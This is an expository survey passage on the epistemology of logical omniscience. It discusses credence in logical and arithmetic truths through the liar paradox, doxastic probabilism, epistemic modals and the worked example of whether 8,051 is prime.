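Howson objects that the agent's background information should already settle whether T is an adequate explanation, so she shouldn't be in doubt about it. This again requires the agent to be omniscient, this time about explanation. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, grants Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but attacks the revisions to it, which he considers "either unsound or under-motivated".

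In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) consider the implication from evidence to theory instead of from theory to evidence. They propose that a theory gains support as we become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for what we know. In Einstein's case, we would become more confident that Mercury's orbit could have its excess precession only if relativity were true. But this can't just be confidence in the material conditional E ⊃ T. When E is certain, that conditional has the same probability as T, so becoming more confident of it couldn't explain becoming more confident of T.

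## The liar sentence, and doubt about logic itself

Zoe didn't know the remote digit of π, and Einstein didn't know what his theory entailed, because neither had done the calculation. But a person can also doubt a logical truth after doing all the relevant work. Williams (2018), in *Rational Illogicality*, takes his example from the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". We can then reason as follows:

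1. L or not-L.
2. If L, then L and not-L.
3. If not-L, then L and not-L.
4. Therefore, L and not-L.

Line 1 is an instance of excluded middle, a law of classical logic, which the probability axioms assume. Lines 2 and 3 also need the T-scheme, the principle that L is true if and only if L. Suppose L. Then L is true, by the T-scheme. But L is the claim that L is not true, so not-L also follows. Now suppose not-L. This denies that L is not true, so L is true, and L follows by the T-scheme. Both suppositions therefore lead to a contradiction.

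The axioms require a credence of 1 in line 1 and 0 in line 4, and don't let credence fall from a premise to its consequences. If the argument is valid, nobody can meet all three requirements. Williams imagines two philosophers who respond differently. Ada, who has been reading Hartry Field, gives up excluded middle. She assigns "L or not-L" a credence of 0 because it leads to a contradiction. Beth, who has been reading an early paper by Timothy Williamson, keeps classical logic and rejects the T-scheme, so she remains certain of "L or not-L".

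Suppose Zoe fully understands both arguments. She thinks that either Ada or Beth is right but can't tell which, so her credence in "L or not-L" is 0.5. A faster computer wouldn't help her, because Ada and Beth disagree about which steps of reasoning are valid.

Ada and Beth both call Zoe irrational, since one thinks rationality requires a credence of 0 and the other a credence of 1. Zoe thinks one of them is right, so it seems she has to agree that she is irrational. Williams compares this with a disagreement over whether Valentin is in the kitchen or the garden. In one sense Zoe ought to believe whichever is true, and a credence of 0.5 falls short of that, but nobody would call her irrational for it. Rationality is supposed to guide people who don't know what they ought to believe in this sense, and it can't do so if it requires them to have the right answer. Williams concludes that Zoe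 ought to be certain of logical truths only in the sense in which she ought to be certain where Valentin is.

### Coherence without a fixed logic

If logic doesn't determine which credences are rational, something else has to. Williams starts from the accuracy argument, on which credences are flawed if some others are closer to the truth in every world, and asks which worlds should count. His answer relies on the agent's own use of "must". She is irrational if, for her, it *must* be that some other credences are more accurate than hers. For her, it must be that A exactly when A is true in every world she leaves open. These are her epistemically possible worlds, except that a world can now be any assignment of truth values to claims, however illogical.

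Williams calls the resulting view doxastic probabilism. As in Pettigrew's Personal Probabilism, an agent's credences have to be weighted averages of the truth values in her open worlds, but Williams selects those worlds by her "must" rather than by what she has ruled out. Two of the old axioms now become:

- If, for the agent, it must be that A, then her credence in A is 1.
- If, for her, it must be that exactly one of A and B is true when C is true, and that neither is true when C isn't, then her credence in C is the sum of her credences in A and B.

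Suppose Zoe comes to favour Beth's view. She puts 0.7 of her credence on classical worlds, where the T-scheme fails, and 0.3 on a world like the one Ada describes, where neither L nor its negation holds.

| Open world | Weight | L | not-L | L or not-L | L and not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, L holds | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classical, not-L holds | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither holds | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
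| Zoe's credence | | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Her credences in L and not-L sum to 0.7, which would be incoherent under the ordinary axioms. Under the revised rules the sum is correct, because her credence in "L or not-L" is also 0.7, and exactly one of L and not-L is true in every world where that disjunction is true. She need not be certain of the disjunction, since it fails in one of her worlds.

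The zeros in the third row depend on a particular view of the liar. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, interprets such numbers as the credence that an omniscient person would have in a claim with that status. Someone who thought L was half true would put 0.5 there, and someone who thought it was both true and false would put 1. Supervaluationists, who developed their view mainly for vague words, hold that a disjunction can be true when neither side is. On their view a colour swatch on the border between red and orange is "red or not red", although neither half of that is true. Applied to Zoe's weights, the four views give these credences:

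| View of L in the third world | L | not-L | L or not-L | L and not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Half true | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Both true and false | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Supervaluationist | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, Zoe is certain of the disjunction although her credences in its two sides sum to only 0.7. This is why the second rule doesn't mention "or". A rule about disjunctions would presuppose how they behave, which is one of the things in dispute.

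### What the accuracy argument takes for granted

A defender of the ordinary axioms might say that Zoe would be more accurate if her credences in L and not-L were 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. The new credences are more accurate in every world only if we leave out the world where neither L nor not-L holds. Her inaccuracy over these two claims would fall from 0.89 to 0.845 if L holds and from 0.29 to 0.245 if not-L holds, but it would rise from 0.29 to 0.545 if neither holds.

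Dethier (2022), in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, asks what could justify leaving out the third world. If classical logic is correct, that world can't be actual, and a person who cares only about truth can ignore it. But if it is metaphysically necessary that whales are mammals, the same reasoning excludes every world where they aren't. The accuracy argument would then require even people with no evidence about whales to be certain that whales are mammals. These people would have to believe it while also believing that their evidence didn't support it, which most philosophers consider clearly irrational.

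We learn by observation that whales are mammals, but we can know logical truths without observation. Dethier points out that this is a difference in evidence, which considerations of accuracy alone do not capture. A defender of the ordinary axioms could add a principle about evidence, that even someone with none must rule out every classically inconsistent world. The accuracy argument would then succeed, but it could no longer support logical omniscience, because the added principle already includes it. Dethier doubts that any principle of this kind is true.

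Dethier's criticism removes an apparent advantage that the ordinary axioms had over their rivals, though it doesn't show that the axioms are wrong. Williams, Pettigrew and Dogramaci all use some notion of what an agent's evidence leaves open to her, and the traditional view turns out to need one too. Counting impossible worlds also raises a problem, because closeness to the truth in a world that couldn't have been actual isn't closeness to the truth in any ordinary sense. Dethier suggests that Williams and Pettigrew can say that the measure tracks how well an agent is doing from her own point of view.

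### Necessity and entailment become personal

On Williams's view, "L or not-L" is epistemically necessary for Beth, possible but not necessary for Zoe, and impossible for Ada. It is true in none of Ada's open worlds, so for her it subjectively entails "L and not-L". It doesn't subjectively entail this for Beth or Zoe, because each has open worlds where "L or not-L" is true and "L and not-L" is false.

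This applies to ordinary sentences too. Since a world can be any assignment of truth values, an agent could leave open a world where "there is a hen and a dog" is true and "there is a hen" is false. Taking all coherent probability functions together recovered logical entailment in the case of the endless run of heads, but doing the same with all of Williams's agents recovers almost nothing, because the only claim that follows from a given claim for every agent is that claim itself.

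Conditional certainty still matches subjective entailment when an agent has finitely many open worlds, all with positive weight, and every claim has the value 1 or 0 in each. But we have to calculate the conditional credence by dividing the weight of the worlds where A and B are both true by the weight of the worlds where A is true. The ratio P(A and B)/P(A) can give a different answer, because the agent may leave open a world where A and B are each true but "A and B" isn't.

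Even this match fails when sentences can be half true. In the 2013 paper, conditioning on A means multiplying each world's weight by the value of A there, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. If Zoe put all her credence in a single world where L is half true, conditioning on L would change nothing, and P(L|L) would be 0.5. She wouldn't be certain of L given L, even though L surely entails itself.

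Although logic no longer has a special status, it can still constrain someone who only partly trusts it. Williams's example is Sally, who has read about apparent counterexamples to modus ponens that Vann McGee published in 1985. She is 80% confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but her credence in C is only 0.5. In the worlds where modus ponens holds, A and "if A then C" are true, so C must be true. Those worlds have a weight of 0.8, so her credence in C should be at least 0.8.

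Williams uses this case against rules that apply only when a person recognises that an inference is valid. Sally doesn't recognise this, so such rules would not apply to her. The case is less of a problem for Dogramaci's rules, which depend on what a person can know. Sally can know that if modus ponens is valid and both premises are true, then C is true. She should be 80% confident that modus ponens is valid and both premises are true, so Dogramaci's rule for consequences also requires her to have a credence of at least 0.8 in C.

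### Whether anyone can break the rules

Doxastic probabilism is so permissive that it even allows an agent to doubt doxastic probabilism, since she may leave open a world where the theory is false. Dogramaci worries that nobody could ever break its rules, an objection Pettigrew also had to answer. Dogramaci imagines a student who is certain that he is thinking but is still unsure that he exists after going through Descartes's proof. The first rule requires him to be certain that he exists only if, for him, it must be that he exists. He can say that, for him, he might not exist, and then he has broken no rule.

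The second rule seems no better. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in rain, 1/2 in snow, and only 3/4 in "rain or snow". If she thought it couldn't both rain and snow, the last credence should have been 1. But we can always say that she doesn't rule out both happening.

A small calculation shows how far this strategy can go. Suppose that Zoe's credence is 0.9 in "there is a hen" and only 0.1 in "there is a hen or a dog". If she leaves open all four combinations of truth and falsity for these two sentences, we can find a weight for each by multiplying:

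| "There is a hen" | "There is a hen or a dog" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

These weights sum to 1 and reproduce her credences exactly. The same method works for any finite list of credences between 0 and 1, so an agent who leaves every assignment open can't break the rules. The theory therefore has force only if some agents have closed off some worlds and we can tell this without relying on their credences.

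Dogramaci thinks it is always wrong to call someone irrational when we could avoid it just by adding an open world. He admits that he has no argument for this, and it seems too generous. If a person leaves a world open, that should affect what else she does. If the forecaster leaves open a day with both rain and snow, she should pay something for a bet on both. If she laughs at the bet and corrects her numbers, the better explanation is that she had made a mistake. We could still avoid calling her irrational by supposing that she leaves open a world where "it rains" and "it snows" are each true but "it rains and it snows" is false. However, nothing in her behaviour supports that.

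Dogramaci reports two replies Williams made to a draft of his paper. One is that a person's reasons may help determine which worlds are open to her. The other is that she may *accept* a logic, in a sense in which her present credences don't settle whether she does. If she accepts classical logic, no world with a true contradiction is open to her, and she would be wrong about this if she sincerely said that a contradiction might be true.

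Under the second reply, the rules do constrain people's degrees of belief, but Williams acknowledges that they would then require anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic to be at least as confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. He is therefore wary of claiming that his view solves the whole problem of logical omniscience. It works well for Zoe's doubt about the liar, where she hasn't settled on a logic, but badly for her doubt about a digit of π, where she has.

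A constraint on particular inferences would avoid this problem. Zoe might close off the worlds where an inference's premises hold but its conclusion fails, because she has considered that inference and found it compelling. She would then be irrational to resist it, but she wouldn't be bound by long chains of steps that she has never considered. Many strange worlds would stay open to her, though, and the theory would need an account of what it takes to close one. Dogramaci instead appeals to what Zoe is in a position to know. This makes it possible for her to break the rules, but it gives up the idea that her own "must" determines which rules apply to her.

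### Certainty and the word "must"

Williams finds it very plausible that if an agent is certain of A, then for her it must be that A. But she can be confident of A without being at all confident that it *must* be that A. Goldstein (2021), in *Epistemic modal credence*, describes a burglar, Ari, who has watched a house for hours without seeing any movement. Suppose her credence that the house is empty is 0.95. Her credence that it must be empty is low, because she knows somebody quiet could still be inside. If she then saw security footage that made her certain the house was empty, she would also become certain that it must be empty.

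So the step from A to "it must be that A" preserves certainty but not probability. An inference preserves certainty if a rational agent who is certain of the premise is always certain of the conclusion. It preserves probability if her credence in the conclusion is never lower than her credence in the premise. Paolo Santorio proved that, on ordinary assumptions, an inference can't have the first property without the second. For any A with a credence strictly between 0 and 1,

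P(must A) = P(must A|A) × P(A) + P(must A|not-A) × P(not-A).

If Ari conditionalizes on A, she becomes certain of A. Assuming conditionalizing leaves her rational, she also becomes certain of "must A", so P(must A|A) = 1. The first product is then P(A), so P(must A) is at least 0.95.

Goldstein rejects the assumption that conditionalizing always leaves a rational agent rational. Following a 2007 proposal by Seth Yalcin, he evaluates sentences at a pair of a world and an information state, which is a set of worlds. "The house is empty" is true at a pair if the house is empty in that world, and "the house must be empty" is true if it is empty in every world in the state. Ari's state contains a world where the house is empty and a world where it is occupied. She gives credence 0.95 to the pair of the first world and her state, and 0.05 to the pair of the second world and her state. "The house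 must be empty" is false at both pairs, so her credence in it is 0.

If she only conditionalized on the house being empty, she would drop the second pair and keep the first. She would then be certain both that the house was empty and that it wasn't the case that it must be. Goldstein's rule adds a step, which he calls normalization. She also removes the possibility that the house is occupied from the information state, so "The house must be empty" becomes true at her one remaining pair. Her credences about the house are the same as they would be without this step, which affects only sentences with "must", "might" and "if".

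In the simplest version of this theory, an agent gives weight to only one information state, so her credence in any "must" claim is 0 or 1. Other versions let her spread her credence over several states, which allows intermediate values.

Two inferences with conditionals behave in the same way. Suppose a detective's credences are 0.8 that the gardener committed a murder, 0.15 that the cook did, and 0.05 that the butler did. His credence in "the gardener or the butler did it" is 0.85. But his credence in the butler's guilt given that the gardener didn't do it is only 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so he should have little confidence that if the gardener didn't do it, the butler did. If the detective learns that the cook has an airtight alibi, he becomes certain of both statements.

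The other inference is a form of modus ponens. When a fair die has been rolled, everyone can be certain that if it landed even, then if it didn't land on 2 or 4, it landed on 6. The probability that it landed even is 1/2, but the probability that it landed on 6, given that it didn't land on 2 or 4, is only 1/4. McGee's cases have this nested form. On Goldstein's account, they don't undermine the inference for someone who is certain of both premises, as Sally is, because this form of modus ponens preserves certainty.

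Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, also give up ordinary conditionalization. This lets them keep the principle that the probability of "if A then C" equals the probability of C after updating on A, even though results like Lewis's had seemed to rule it out.

Subjective entailment preserves probability as well as certainty. For Ari, "the house is empty" doesn't subjectively entail "the house must be empty", because she leaves open a pair where the first is true and the second is false. From an inference that preserves certainty, she learns only what she will have to accept if she becomes certain of the premise.

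Even that guarantee requires more than a probability of 1, since the endless run of heads has probability 0 for Zoe but is still an open possibility for her. Goldstein suggests that, for such cases, we record which possibilities are open separately from how probable they are.

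## The number 8,051, and when an arithmetic fact counts as known

Suppose someone asks Zoe whether 8,051 is prime. She sees that it is odd, that its digits add up to 14, and that it doesn't end in 0 or 5, so it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. She stops there and settles on a credence of 0.42 that it is prime. In fact 8,051 is 83 × 97.

Her figure has a good basis. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in every ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime, where ln n is the natural logarithm of n. The logarithm of 8,051 is about 8.99, so about 0.111 of the numbers in its neighbourhood are prime. But 8,051 has already passed three tests that most numbers fail. As Bernstein (2006) notes in *Integer factorization*, more than 70% of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The share that survive is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, which is 4/15. All the primes near 8,051 are among the survivors, so

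P(prime | not divisible by 2, 3 or 5) = 0.111 / (4/15) ≈ 0.42.

A direct count is consistent with this. Of the numbers from 8,001 to 8,100, 26 pass all three tests, and 11 of those (42%) are prime.

If Zoe kept dividing, her credence would at first move further from the truth. A prime would pass every further test, so each test that 8,051 passes must raise her credence that it is prime. It rises to 0.49 after she tries 7, 0.54 after 11, and 0.58 after 13. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so she needs to try at most 24 primes. The 23rd is 83, which divides 8,051. Her credence therefore rises with each of the nineteen divisions from 7 to 79 and drops to 0 at the twentieth.

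The mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that 8,051 came up in a school contest around 1960, with five minutes allowed for factoring it. He was sure he could try every divisor up to 90 in that time, but he suspected that the setter had a trick in mind. A faster method is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

### What certainty of the axioms requires

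"8,051 = 83 × 97" is not a truth of pure logic. Logic fixes the meanings of words like "not", "and", "every" and "equals", but it allows any interpretation of "×". If "×" meant addition, the equation would be false. So an agent who took only logic for granted could coherently give "8,051 is prime" a credence of 0.42.

Very little arithmetic is enough to change this. Raphael Robinson set out a system in 1950 with just seven axioms. It starts from 0 and the idea of a successor, the next number along. Three of the axioms are that 0 is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that every number except 0 is a successor. The other four govern addition and multiplication, with Sy standing for the successor of y:

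- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

By the last axiom, 83 × 97 is 83 × 96 plus 83. Using that axiom 97 times reduces the product to 0 with 83 added to it 97 times. Each of these additions takes 83 uses of the second axiom in the list, so the whole proof uses it 8,051 times. No step is harder than counting. The axioms settle every other sum and product of particular numbers in the same way. They also settle whether any particular number is prime, since there are only finitely many pairs of smaller numbers to multiply.

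Because there are only seven axioms, we can join them into a single claim, R. R entails that 8,051 is composite, and credence never falls from a claim to its consequences, so for a coherent agent

P(8,051 is prime) ≤ 1 − P(R).

If Zoe is certain of R, her credence must be 0. She could keep her credence of 0.42 only by seriously doubting one of the seven axioms. She doesn't seriously doubt any of them, and neither did most people who doubted Fermat's Last Theorem.

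Certainty of R doesn't require certainty of every truth of arithmetic. For example, R entails each instance of "No number is its own successor", for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not the general claim. All seven axioms still hold if we add to the ordinary numbers one extra object that *is* its own successor, and let every sum involving it, and every product involving it except its product with 0, equal the object itself. A coherent agent can therefore be certain of R, and of every instance, while giving half her credence to a world that contains such an object.

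Adding the principle of mathematical induction to R gives Peano arithmetic, which rules out this world. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent and an algorithm can list them, they leave some truth about the ordinary numbers unproved. Someone certain of such axioms can therefore remain coherently unsure of some arithmetical truth.

The only way to remove this freedom altogether is to stipulate that every world contains just the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing added and with ordinary addition and multiplication. Every sentence of arithmetic, including Goldbach's conjecture, then has the same truth value in all worlds, so a coherent agent's credence in it must be 1 or 0. No algorithm could compute all of these credences. The stipulation doesn't affect Zoe's question, because the seven axioms already settle it.

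### Considering a claim and computing it

If everyone's open worlds respect elementary arithmetic, then on Hintikka's definition of knowledge everyone has always known that 8,051 is composite. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to avoid this result. The most direct is to list the sentences an agent knows. Such a list can represent any state of knowledge, but it doesn't help us work out which sentences belong on it.

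A second approach, from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern in 1988, adds a condition to Hintikka's definition. An agent knows a claim when it is true in all her open worlds *and* she is aware of it. This works best for people who lack a concept. A child who has never heard of prime numbers isn't aware of any claim about them, and so knows none. Halpern and Pucella observe that in the standard economic models of unawareness, the agent is likewise unaware of certain basic claims and hence of every claim built from them.

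Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) develop a similar idea in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, but they start from ignorance instead of knowledge. They define a person as ignorant whether A if A is about something she doesn't grasp, or if A is true in some of her open worlds and false in others. They adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who knew whether England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of a nuclear war. The claim "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France", but William was ignorant only of the second.

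Kubyshkina and Petrolo then restate logical omniscience as the principle that someone who isn't ignorant of a claim isn't ignorant of its consequences. In ordinary possible-worlds models, this fails for a fairly trivial reason. A contradiction is false in every world, so nobody is ignorant whether it is true. But it entails that it will rain in Lima tomorrow, and people can be ignorant of that. Two narrower principles do hold in those models. Nobody is ignorant whether a tautology is true, and anyone ignorant of a claim is also ignorant of any equivalent claim. Both fail when Kubyshkina and Petrolo add their condition about grasping.

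None of this helps much with 8,051. In their system, a person who grasps everything a logical truth is about isn't ignorant of it. The same goes for arithmetic if it holds in all the worlds, so Zoe, who understands "8,051" and "prime", would not count as ignorant of whether 8,051 is prime. The original awareness model is more flexible, because it lets the modeller leave any sentence out of Zoe's awareness. But it would be odd to call her unaware of a claim she is investigating. In her case, "aware" would have to mean that she has worked it out.

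The third approach makes this explicit. Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 that an agent has an algorithm that takes a claim and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and that she knows the claim when the algorithm returns "yes". Zoe's algorithm divides by 2, 3 and 5. Given "8,051 is composite", it returns "?", so she doesn't know it. If she extended the algorithm to all the primes up to 89, it would return "yes".

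This matches what we would ordinarily say, but it makes knowledge relative to a method. Halpern and Pucella point out that "knows that a number is prime" would come to mean "knows by one particular algorithm that it is prime". The two ways of factoring 8,051 show why this matters, and they also raise a problem for Bjerring's test of what an agent can easily come to know. Zoe can come to know that 8,051 is composite by twenty more divisions, or by a single subtraction if she thinks of 90². Anyone who remembers some school algebra knows enough to use the subtraction, so whether the fact is "easy" for Zoe depends mostly on whether the idea occurs to her.

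The fourth approach adds impossible worlds, which Veikko Rantala used for this purpose in 1982. Zoe has an open world where 8,051 is composite and another where it is prime. The second is impossible, but she doesn't know that. She knows that 8,051 is composite when it is composite in all her open worlds, including any impossible ones. Halpern and Pucella find this the natural model for their example, in which Alice doesn't know whether some number n is prime. In an awareness model, Alice might have just one open world, where n has its actual status. She wouldn't know the answer, but she also wouldn't regard the other answer as possible, which seems a poor description of being unsure.

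### How the accounts differ once there are credences

If we ignore credences, the four approaches are equally powerful. Halpern and Pucella recall a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, however incoherent, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. For impossible worlds, the proof uses a single world where only those sentences are true. For awareness, it uses an agent with no open worlds. Every claim is then trivially true in all of her worlds, so her awareness alone determines what she knows.

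Credences rule out the second trick, because weights that sum to 1 have to go on at least one world. In an awareness model that world must be genuinely possible, and everything the agent knows is true there, so she can no longer know a contradiction. More importantly, Halpern and Pucella prove that the ordinary axioms of probability remain valid in such a model, so logically equivalent claims always have the same probability. Limited awareness restricts what Zoe knows but does not affect her credences. Halpern and Pucella think this is acceptable if the probabilities are meant to be objective, but wrong if they are meant to represent an agent's own view of how likely things are.

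They prove the opposite result for impossible worlds, where the only limit on a claim's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. The weights on the worlds still sum to 1, but nothing constrains which claims are true together in a world. Suppose Zoe's credence is 0.42 that 8,051 is prime, 0.70 that it is composite, and 0.90 that it is both. Some set of weights will reproduce even these numbers. The same is true under Williams's rules for an agent who leaves every assignment of truth values open.

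Halpern and Pucella leave the other two approaches out of this comparison, since a list or an algorithm determines what an agent knows without reference to worlds or their weights. Where arithmetic holds in every possible world, the accounts treat Zoe as follows:

| Account | When Zoe knows that 8,051 is composite | Her credence that it is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Standard worlds | Always | 0 |
| Awareness | When she is aware of the claim | 0 |
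| Algorithmic knowledge | When her algorithm returns "yes" | Not settled by the algorithm |
| Impossible worlds | When it is true in all her open worlds, impossible ones included | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Only the last of these accounts can *explain* a credence of 0.42, but it would explain any other number just as well, so it needs a principled way of choosing the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people rarely list the possibilities they are considering, and instead describe them in outline and check only for obvious faults. A modeller can do the same by taking the few numbers whose primality matters to the agent, allowing every combination of "prime" and "composite", and deleting only the worlds that fail some quick test. A quick test might show that 3 is prime, but not whether 2^24036583 − 1 is.

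If Zoe is interested in 8,051 and 8,053, which also passes her three tests, she has four worlds. Treating the two questions as independent gives these weights:

| 8,051 | 8,053 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| prime | prime | 0.18 |
| prime | composite | 0.24 |
| composite | prime | 0.24 |
| composite | composite | 0.34 |

Zoe knows that only one of these rows is really possible, but she doesn't know that it is the third. When she finds the factors of 8,051, she deletes the first two rows and scales up her credences in the rest. Her credence that 8,053 is prime stays at 0.42, as it should if the two questions are independent.

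List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, builds a general theory along these lines, one that restores coherence. He begins with a collection of sentences and a notion of which sets of them are "tenable" for the agent. She might find the axioms of arithmetic tenable together with the denial of some complicated theorem, because she is unable to establish that they conflict. He imposes four conditions:

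- No sentence is tenable together with its negation.
- Any part of a tenable set is tenable.
- The empty set is tenable.
- Any tenable set can grow into a tenable set that contains, for each sentence, either it or its negation.

These complete tenable sets serve as the agent's worlds, and her credences are ordinary weights on them. Zoe's credences that 8,051 is prime and that it isn't must therefore sum to 1, which rules out the silly numbers above but allows 0.42 and 0.58. List also says that some sentences "subjectively entail" another when they are not tenable together with its negation. His fourth condition makes this definition agree with the one in terms of open worlds. For Zoe, the seven axioms don't subjectively entail that 8,051 is composite, though they do entail it.

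### Worlds with no obvious mistakes

List lets the modeller decide what is tenable. We would also like Zoe to be a competent reasoner. She may treat as possible a world with a deeply hidden inconsistency, but not one where 2 + 2 = 5, or where A and "if A then B" are true and B is false. Bjerring shows that this modest requirement is very hard to meet.

The difficulty is easy to see with 8,051. Consider these sentences:

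1. 83 × 90 = 7,470.
2. 83 × 7 = 581.
3. 7,470 + 581 = 8,051.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, then 83 × 97 = 8,051.
5. If 83 × 97 = 8,051, then 8,051 is not prime.

In a complete world, each sentence or its negation is true. Suppose 8,051 is prime in such a world. If all five sentences are true there, a simple inference must fail somewhere, since together they lead to "8,051 is not prime" in a couple of steps. If one of them is false, the world contains a mistake in very easy arithmetic. In either case, Zoe would reject the world as soon as she looked at the right part of it.

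Bjerring proves the general version for the logic of "not" and "if". He calls an inconsistency blatant if it takes one of these forms:

- A and not-A are both true.
- A and "if A then B" are true, but B is false.
- "If A then B" is false, although A is false or B is true.

Suppose a complete world contains none of these. Then not-A is true there exactly when A is not, and "if A then B" is true exactly when A is not true or B is. These are the ordinary truth tables for "not" and "if", and we can define "and" and "or" from those two words. So some assignment of true and false to the basic sentences gives all the truth values in this world, which makes the world consistent. Every complete world with any inconsistency therefore has a blatant one.

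If Zoe's open worlds may contain blatant inconsistencies, the model represents a competent reasoner as someone who hasn't ruled out obvious absurdities. If they may not, all of her worlds are consistent, and she is logically omniscient again.

An obvious response is to let worlds be incomplete, so that a world could make 8,051 prime and have no truth value for "83 × 97 = 8,051". Mark Jago developed a model with gaps of this kind, in which the open worlds are only subtly incoherent. Bjerring replies that a competent agent should notice a missing obvious truth as quickly as an obvious falsehood. He proves that if she needs at most m steps to notice that a sentence has no truth value in a world, she can find a fault in any incoherent world within m + 2 steps. If m is small, an agent with very modest abilities will reject every such world, and so will count as omniscient. Jago could deny that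 gaps are so easy to notice, but he would then have to explain why a competent agent can leave open a world with no truth value for something as simple as 83 × 7 = 581. Bjerring concludes that a satisfactory model of this type is hard, if not impossible, to find.

List has a better answer, because his collection of sentences can be very small. If Zoe is considering only whether 8,051 and 8,053 are prime, her worlds settle both questions, and none of them contains a blatant inconsistency. Once she also considers sentences 1 to 5, she rejects every small set that contains an obvious mistake. By List's second condition, she must then reject every larger set that contains one of those small sets, so no world where 8,051 is prime remains open to her. This seems right for a calculation of five lines, since a person who has all five in mind and sees that each is correct has practically done the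 calculation. The same requirement would be much too demanding for a proof with a million lines, even if she could check each one at a glance. List can correctly reply that she never considers a million lines at once, but his theory would then have to explain how her credences should change as she starts considering some sentences and stops considering others.

### Whether the ignorance is about words

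Stalnaker has long defended an account that avoids impossible worlds by identifying what a sentence expresses with the set of possible worlds where it is true. All truths of arithmetic then express the same thing, the set of all possible worlds, and everybody believes it. But Zoe doesn't know whether the sentence "8,051 is prime" expresses it. What the sentence expresses is contingent, since people could have used the numeral "8,051" for some other number. Her credence of 0.42 is a credence that this sentence is true, and it can be coherent.

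People do sometimes talk this way. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. The account also fits how Zoe arrived at her figure. She asked, in effect, how many sentences of the form "n is prime" are true when n is a numeral near "8,051" that passes three tests on its digits, and the answer was 11 out of 26.

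But unlike Schwarz with the Fahrenheit scale, Zoe knows the conventions. She knows that "8,051" stands for 8 thousands, 5 tens and 1, and she knows what "prime" means. In every possible world where people use the words this way, the sentence "8,051 is prime" is false. So if she has ruled out the worlds with other conventions, she has no world left where the sentence is true, and her credence in it should be 0. Stalnaker could say that she knows each convention but hasn't combined them to work out what the whole sentence expresses. That sounds right, but then her problem is a failure to combine what she knows, and it no longer matters that what she knows is about words.

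Schwarz tests the account on a proof that he gave to his ten-year-old daughter, of the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Take a number with two digits, a and b. It is 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b. The rule works the same way for longer numbers, and Zoe relied on it when she added up the digits of 8,051:

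8,051 = (8 × 999) + (0 × 99) + (5 × 9) + (8 + 0 + 5 + 1).

Every term except the last bracket is divisible by 3. The bracket is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 8,051 does too.

According to Schwarz, his daughter already knew everything he told her, including how two-digit numerals work and that nine times anything is divisible by 3. This holds even if we take each step to be about words, so the proof didn't give her the new information about language that the metalinguistic account requires. A defender might answer that she did learn a new fact about words, namely that the sentence stating the rule is true. But she already had all the information, linguistic and otherwise, that settles whether the sentence is true, and the account doesn't explain how she could have had it without knowing that the sentence is true. The example seems decisive against the view that mathematical ignorance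 is only ignorance about language.

Schwarz is also dissatisfied with impossible worlds. He describes making a bad chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two, and asks what impossible situation he is supposed to have had in mind when he thought the move was safe. Perhaps it was one where the opponent's bishop couldn't move to the square it needed, but he knew that it could, and the same goes for every other step. This is Bjerring's problem again, since any definite way of filling in the details includes something the person would reject at once.

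Schwarz himself thinks such people lack access to information they already have. They have stored everything they need, but not in the form the task requires, and converting it may be difficult. Some theories place the information in separate fragments of the mind. Schwarz considers this approach promising but too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He wants a model that neither assumes instant access nor describes in detail how the mind works, but he admits there may not be one.

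His diagnosis explains why Zoe needs no new information to factor 8,051, only some time or a bright idea. But if the answer is already somewhere in her head, it is unclear why, before she finds it, 42 cents should be a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if 8,051 is prime. Impossible worlds and Stalnaker's uncertain sentences, whatever their other problems, at least provide an object for her credence of 0.42.

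## Dr Watson's logic puzzle, and knowledge that has not been put together

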